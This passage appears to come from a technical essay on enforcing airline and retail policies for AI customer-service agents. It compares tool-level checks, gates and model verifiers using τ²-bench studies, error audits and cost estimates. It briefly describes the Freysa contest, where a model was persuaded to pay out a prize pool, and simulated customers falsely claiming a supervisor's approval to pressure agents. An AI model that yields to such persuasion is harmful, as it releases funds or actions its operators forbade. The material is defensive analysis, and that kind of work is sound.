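The function relied entirely on the model's judgement about whether to pay. A tool that checked the pool's transaction records would have found no incoming $100, but that might not have been enough, since the attacker could have sent a real $100 first. No code enforced the rule that no one should receive the money. Code can do this without looking up any records, by refusing every outgoing transfer or by leaving the function out.

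Such a check would also have ended the contest, because the organisers wanted the prize to be winnable. Freysa therefore doesn't show that a company made this mistake in a real payment system. One success in 482 messages doesn't give a useful failure rate either, because entrants could learn from earlier attempts and were competing for a growing prize. The contest does show that hundreds of refusals are weak evidence that a model will refuse the next request, and that a single wrong call can lose all the money the tool can pay out.

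## What duplicate checks cost

The retail cancellation tool in τ²-bench checks that an order is pending before cancelling it. If an operator puts a gate in front of the tool that also checks the order's status, the gate can prevent a forbidden cancellation only when the tool's own check is faulty. The airline cancellation tool has no such check, so a gate is the only software enforcing the rule. The two gates take about as much effort to write, run and maintain, but the airline gate prevents far more forbidden cancellations.

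A gate can contain both rules that duplicate a tool's own checks and rules that don't. The retail gate that Yu and colleagues compiled has five rules. Two check an order's status, which the cancellation tool already checks. Another requires the customer's confirmation, which the retail tools don't check, and accounts for 84% of the gate's 208 refusals. An operator therefore has to look for duplicates rule by rule.

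### Gates in front of self-enforcing tools

Reddy and colleagues tested duplicate checks by adding gates to the retail tools. On eight tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 conversations without the gates and 37 of 64 with them. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the gates may have done no harm, but a test this small could miss a real loss of several percentage points.

The researchers attribute most of the drop to an encoding error in the gates. After a refusal, the agent corrected its request and tried again, but a gate blocked the corrected call even though the tool would have accepted it. A duplicate check changes the outcome only when it disagrees with the tool, either because it has caught a mistake in the tool or because it has made one itself, as happened here.

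Some checks catch little or nothing. Reddy and colleagues also added a gate to part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly. The gate refused no calls in 200 test cases, because the errors were mostly of other kinds and bad calls generally returned an error anyway. In WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks with permissive tools, only one of five trial gates refused anything. When tools enforce their own rules, the researchers advise either leaving out the redundant gate or putting the policy rule in the tool itself.

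### Refusals of valid calls

A check that exists nowhere else can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited five airline gates, counting each refusal as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution includes the refused call and as correct otherwise.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Wrong | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
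| Baggage charges and removals | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

Of the 320 refusals, 63 were wrong, and 40 of those came from the baggage gate. The researchers still included that gate among the four in their main experiment, because they had settled on the four before they finished judging each gate.

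The last column shows how the agent's success rate changed when the researchers dropped one gate and kept the other four. Only the cancellation gate improved success. The passenger gate made no mistakes, yet success rose without it. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these changes, and the passenger gate refused only nine times, so its result may well be chance. But a correct refusal can also leave the agent stuck, so an operator should measure a gate's accuracy and its effect on task success separately.

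The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what the agent has to do next. If a gate requires the agent to read a booking first, the agent can read it and resend the call. But if the baggage gate miscalculates the charge, it will refuse every correct call.

Kang and colleagues found heavier losses when they tested the guard code of Zwerdling and colleagues on the 50 airline tasks. The code refused between 71% and 79% of attempted changes, depending on the agent's model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, success on single attempts fell from 81.5% to 58.5%. Of the 26 tasks that require a change, the agent solved 13 in all four attempts without the guard code and 5 with it. Kang and colleagues developed a competing system. They judged refusals by whether the task required a change, not by reading every call, but the loss of completed tasks doesn't depend on that judgement.

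### Defects in rules drafted by a model

A language model can draft rules quickly, but somebody has to find the faulty ones. Yu and colleagues had a model read each policy five times and counted the drafts that named real tools but couldn't work as written.

| Defect | Airline, 79 drafts | Retail, 53 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| The rule needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
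| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

Ordinary code found all of these by comparing each draft with the list of tools and two small tables, which takes little compute. Most of the other drafts repeated one another, leaving ten rules from the 79 drafts.

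A stronger commercial model drafted 91 airline rules for $1.02, and six of them needed an argument that the tool doesn't take. Another rule required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, but the domain has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call. It remained in the set until the gate loaded its rules.

These checks test one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass and still block each other, for example if each covers the tool that satisfies the other. The researchers built such a pair, and their software loaded it without an error.

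Comparing a rule with the tool list also cannot show that the rule has the wrong meaning. The reversed telecom rule, which banned payment requests for overdue bills, passed every structural check, although about half of all successful runs contained a payment request. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line. It was correct there and would have blocked none of 44 recorded calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this useful protection, so the operator should judge a rule separately for each tool it guards.

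### Time, money and database reads

The compiled gate of Yu and colleagues took an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 recorded calls. Conversations lasted an average of 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 seconds without it. The decisions were too fast to explain this difference, which probably came from the extra turns after a refusal or from chance. With the researchers' version of a model-based verifier, conversations averaged 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than with the gate. The verifier made 347 model calls in 250 conversations.

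The gate takes 3 microseconds because it uses facts saved from earlier tool results instead of reading the database, so it can miss a later change to a record. A re-verifying tool that reads the flight table at the moment of payment has to wait for the database to respond.

Kang and colleagues estimated how many extra reads Zwerdling and colleagues' guard code makes. The code has a separate function for each policy rule, and each function looks up the facts it needs. The researchers based their estimate on the program text and a count of calls because they didn't record or time the reads.

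| Airline tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reads per conversation, guard code | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra turns, guard code | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Extra turns, model verifier | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Cost of 200 conversations, no check | $10.83 | $47.07 | $18.48 |
| Cost with guard code | $11.67 | $58.76 | $21.45 |
| Cost with model verifier | $13.08 | $50.26 | $19.86 |
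| Seconds per conversation, no check | 32.4 | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| Seconds with model verifier | 45.3 | 57.7 | 112.3 |

The first three rows cover only the tasks that require a change. The estimates of extra reads are midpoints of wide ranges, such as 3 to 12 for GPT-5.4.

At a hypothetical 5 milliseconds per read, nine reads would add 45 milliseconds to a conversation that already lasts over half a minute. Querying another company's system may be slower or incur a charge for each request. An operator can measure the added time and charges by running the check in log-only mode for a week. If several rules use the same booking, the tool should read it once and pass it to all of them, which also prevents the rules from using different versions.

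The guard code makes no model calls, but with Sonnet and Gemini it cost more than the verifier that calls a model before every change, probably because the agent had to generate more messages after so many refusals. A wrong refusal can therefore cost an operator more in model fees than the check itself.

A smaller verifier also saves time. When Kang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, the average conversation took 32.8 seconds, almost the same as with no check. But the share of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%.

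### How copies drift apart

An airline's compensation rate might appear in the model's prompt, a gate, the certificate tool and a page on the company's website. Suppose the airline raises the rate for a cancelled flight from $100 to $120 per passenger, and someone updates the tool but forgets the gate. Kim and her companion are now due $240, but the gate refuses that amount because it still uses the old rate, which gives $200. If the agent then asks for $200, the gate allows the call but the tool refuses it. No amount can pass both checks, and the two refusal messages contradict each other.

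If the programmer had updated the gate and the tool but not the prompt, the agent would offer Kim $200 and the tool would reject the payment. This error is easier to recover from because the rejection includes the right amount, but the agent would already have told Kim the wrong one.

When two checks run in sequence, a call goes through only if both allow it. If one check is an outdated copy that is too strict, it blocks valid calls and affects customers immediately. If the outdated copy is too loose, the other check still blocks the calls it wrongly allows, so nobody notices the fault until someone removes the stricter check as a duplicate.

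A copy of a policy can differ from the original from the start. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn the airline policy into a checklist for their verifier, and a second model call reviewed the checklist against the original. When the researchers compared the two by hand, they found that the checklist stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 in part. It left out one, the ban on changing cabin after a passenger has flown part of a trip. It also gave gold members in business class three free bags, while the policy gives them four. A tool using the checklist's number would charge these passengers $50 for a fourth bag that should be free.

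The verifier also applied parts of the checklist too literally. In one task, a customer replied "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because the reply wasn't simply "yes". The agent solved this task in all four attempts without the verifier and in only one with it.

Comparing two copies won't reveal a mistake that both contain. Under the airline policy, basic-economy flights can't be modified, but a later clause lets any passenger change cabin if the flights stay the same. Yu and colleagues compiled a rule that blocked such changes, and the hand-written rule they used to check the gate blocked them too. The two sets of rules agreed on all 228 airline calls that the gate would have refused, and only a separate review of the conversations exposed the error.

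It helps to keep the original text available. Kang and colleagues tested two versions of their verifier. One had only the checklist and had to block a change if any item failed. The other also had the full policy and could decide that an item didn't apply. It blocked 44% of attempted changes, compared with 60% for the checklist-only version, and success on single attempts at tasks requiring a change rose from 29% to 44%. Since the versions differed in both the text and the decision rule, it's unclear which mattered more.

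### One check or several

The first argument for a single check is clear responsibility. If only the certificate tool decides whether Kim qualifies, a programmer knows where to find and correct the rule. Each extra copy of the check needs its own tests, and each team may assume that another team's copy covers a difficult case. James Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test thoroughly also favours having less code.

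That single check belongs in the tool, where it applies to every caller and can read the records at the moment of the change. Once the tool checks a rule correctly, a gate adds no protection for that rule, though it can still save time by refusing an invalid request before the agent has promised anything.

Supporters of layered defence can reply that no check is always correct. Suppose that the tool misses 2% of forbidden calls, and that a gate misses a share *s* of the calls that the tool misses. Together they let through

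2% × *s*.

If the gate also misses 2% and its mistakes are independent of the tool's, the result is 0.04%. If half of the tool's misses also get past the gate, the result is 1%. If the gate is an exact copy of the tool, *s* is 1 and the gate adds nothing. Two programmers who work from the same ambiguous sentence, as with the cabin rule, may come close to this.

Layered checks work better when they use different information. Kang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier accepted the claim and allowed the change, but the tool checked the card's actual balance and rejected it. In another case, the verifier accepted a flight that didn't exist on the requested date, which the tool also rejected. The tool could look up the balance and the flight, and the verifier could judge what the customer had agreed to.

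The cap on payments discussed earlier is useful for the same reason, and the operator rarely has to update it. For most rules that a tool can evaluate, one check in the tool and a rough limit outside it are a better use of effort than two full copies of the rule.

### Exceptions and the loss of discretion

If a passenger explains that they missed the 24-hour cancellation limit by ten minutes because the website was down, an airline employee might cancel the booking anyway, but a tool that applies the written rule will refuse. Applying the rule strictly stops persuasive liars, but it also prevents reasonable exceptions, and customers with unusual problems are the most likely to be harmed.

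The policy's rules differ in who may waive them. If part of a trip has been flown, the agent can't cancel it and has to transfer the customer to an employee. Even an employee can't change the number of passengers on a booking. A designer should record who, if anyone, can waive each rule, because a refusal needs a different message when an exception is possible.

The exception should be another record the tool can check. An employee with the right authority records which booking the exception covers, which rule to waive, the largest amount allowed, the reason and an expiry date. The certificate or cancellation tool reads this entry along with the other records and marks the entry as used after acting on it. The agent can ask for an exception but has no permission to create one.

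The tool can also use records to test the common claim that someone has already approved a request. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers said that a supervisor named Mark had approved their request by phone. Under this pressure, the number of forbidden requests that the agent with the model verifier refused in all four attempts fell from 24 out of 24 to 21. A tool that looked for a record of Mark's approval would get the same result however insistent the customer was.

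Employees have to handle exceptions to duplicate checks, and customers have to wait while they do. Yu and colleagues describe a customer who confirmed a booking that then failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent could have asked her to confirm again, but it transferred her to an employee. Its summary included the rule's identifier, so the employee could see at once what had happened.

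The operator should track how often employees waive each rule. If they waive the same rule every week, either the code implements the policy incorrectly or the policy needs changing. Because people can use exceptions to commit fraud, those who grant them shouldn't also receive the money, and someone else should review a sample.

### A break-even sum

An operator can estimate whether a check is worth having from a few quantities. Let *N* be the number of requests per year and *v* the share that are forbidden and that only this check would stop. Let *L* be the average loss from each of those, *F* the number of valid requests that the check wrongly refuses, and *C* the cost of each wrong refusal. With *d* for the cost of delay per request and *U* for yearly upkeep, the yearly benefit is

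*N* × *v* × *L* − *F* × *C* − *N* × *d* − *U*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An airline receives 100,000 requests a year for refunds or certificates. Of these, 1,000 are forbidden, with an average loss of $150 each. The check wrongly refuses 495 of the 99,000 valid requests, and each wrong refusal takes $12 of an employee's time to sort out. Delay costs a fifth of a cent per request, and upkeep takes $20,000 of a programmer's time.

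| | Only check | Second copy, where the tool already stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $150,000 | $1,500 |
| Wrong refusals | −$5,940 | −$5,940 |
| Delay | −$200 | −$200 |
| Upkeep | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Yearly result | +$123,860 | −$24,640 |

The second column rests on the generous assumption that the copy catches every forbidden request the tool misses. It also rests on the assumption that the copy wrongly refuses requests the tool would allow. An exact copy would add no wrong refusals, but it would also prevent no losses. With these figures, the tool would have to miss about 17% of forbidden requests before the second copy's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and an operator who found a miss rate that high would do better to repair the tool.

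The result depends heavily on the cost of a wrong refusal. If each one drives away a customer worth $200, the wrong refusals cost $99,000. The only check still produces a net gain of $30,800, but the second copy now loses $117,700 per year.

The same prices give a break-even rate for each gate. If a correct refusal saves $150 and a wrong one costs $12, at least 7.4% of a gate's refusals must be correct just to cover the cost of its mistakes. If a wrong refusal costs $200, the minimum is 57%. In the audit by Reddy and colleagues, four of the five gates meet both minimums, but the baggage gate was correct only 5% of the time and meets neither.

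An average loss can obscure the risk of a rare, very large one. If there is a 10% chance each year that a fault causes the tool to pay out $500,000 before anyone notices, a second check that would stop it is worth $50,000 per year, more than it costs. But a limit on total payments per hour would prevent most of that loss with far less upkeep and hardly any wrong refusals.

### Ways to cut the cost

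The most direct remedy for drift is to write each rule once. The certificate tool, the gate and the page that employees use can all call the same function, such as `compensation_due(reservation, flights, rule_version)`. When the airline changes its rate, the programmer changes one stored value. Programs written in different languages can call the function as a service, but they then all depend on that service being available. A mistake in a shared function also affects every program that uses it, so someone other than its programmer should write test cases directly from the policy.

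The same function can handle a preview call, like the `quote_compensation` function described earlier, which prevents some refusals and broken promises. The check at payment then applies the same rule as the preview, unless the airline has changed the rule in between.

Replaying old conversations can expose a bad rule before it affects customers. Yu and colleagues flagged any rule-tool pair that would have refused at least 90% of the calls in successful conversations. The reversed telecom rule exceeded this threshold, at 95.9%.

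The airline rules would have refused 31 of the 43 calls (72%) to the flight-change tool in successful conversations. Fifteen of those refusals came from the faulty cabin rule, and most of the others concerned a second change on a single confirmation. An operator should read a sample of refusals even when the rate is below the threshold. Replay also gives no information about actions that rarely occur. The successful airline conversations contained no calls to `send_certificate`, so a rule for that tool would need handwritten test cases.

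The last choice is which rules to leave in the prompt. Hong and colleagues point out that removing an enforced rule makes the prompt shorter and cheaper, and may help the model follow the remaining rules. But an agent that knows a rule can act correctly the first time instead of learning it from an error. They add that researchers have paid little attention to this trade-off.

A reasonable starting point is to keep in the prompt the rules that affect what the agent tells the customer before it calls a tool. The agent should know that the airline compensates passengers for some cancelled flights but not for general inconvenience. It doesn't need the rule that allows one certificate per reservation, because it can't see the records needed to apply it. It doesn't need the rate of $100 per passenger either. If the prompt includes an instruction to call `quote_compensation` instead, nobody has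 to remember to update the prompt when the rate changes.
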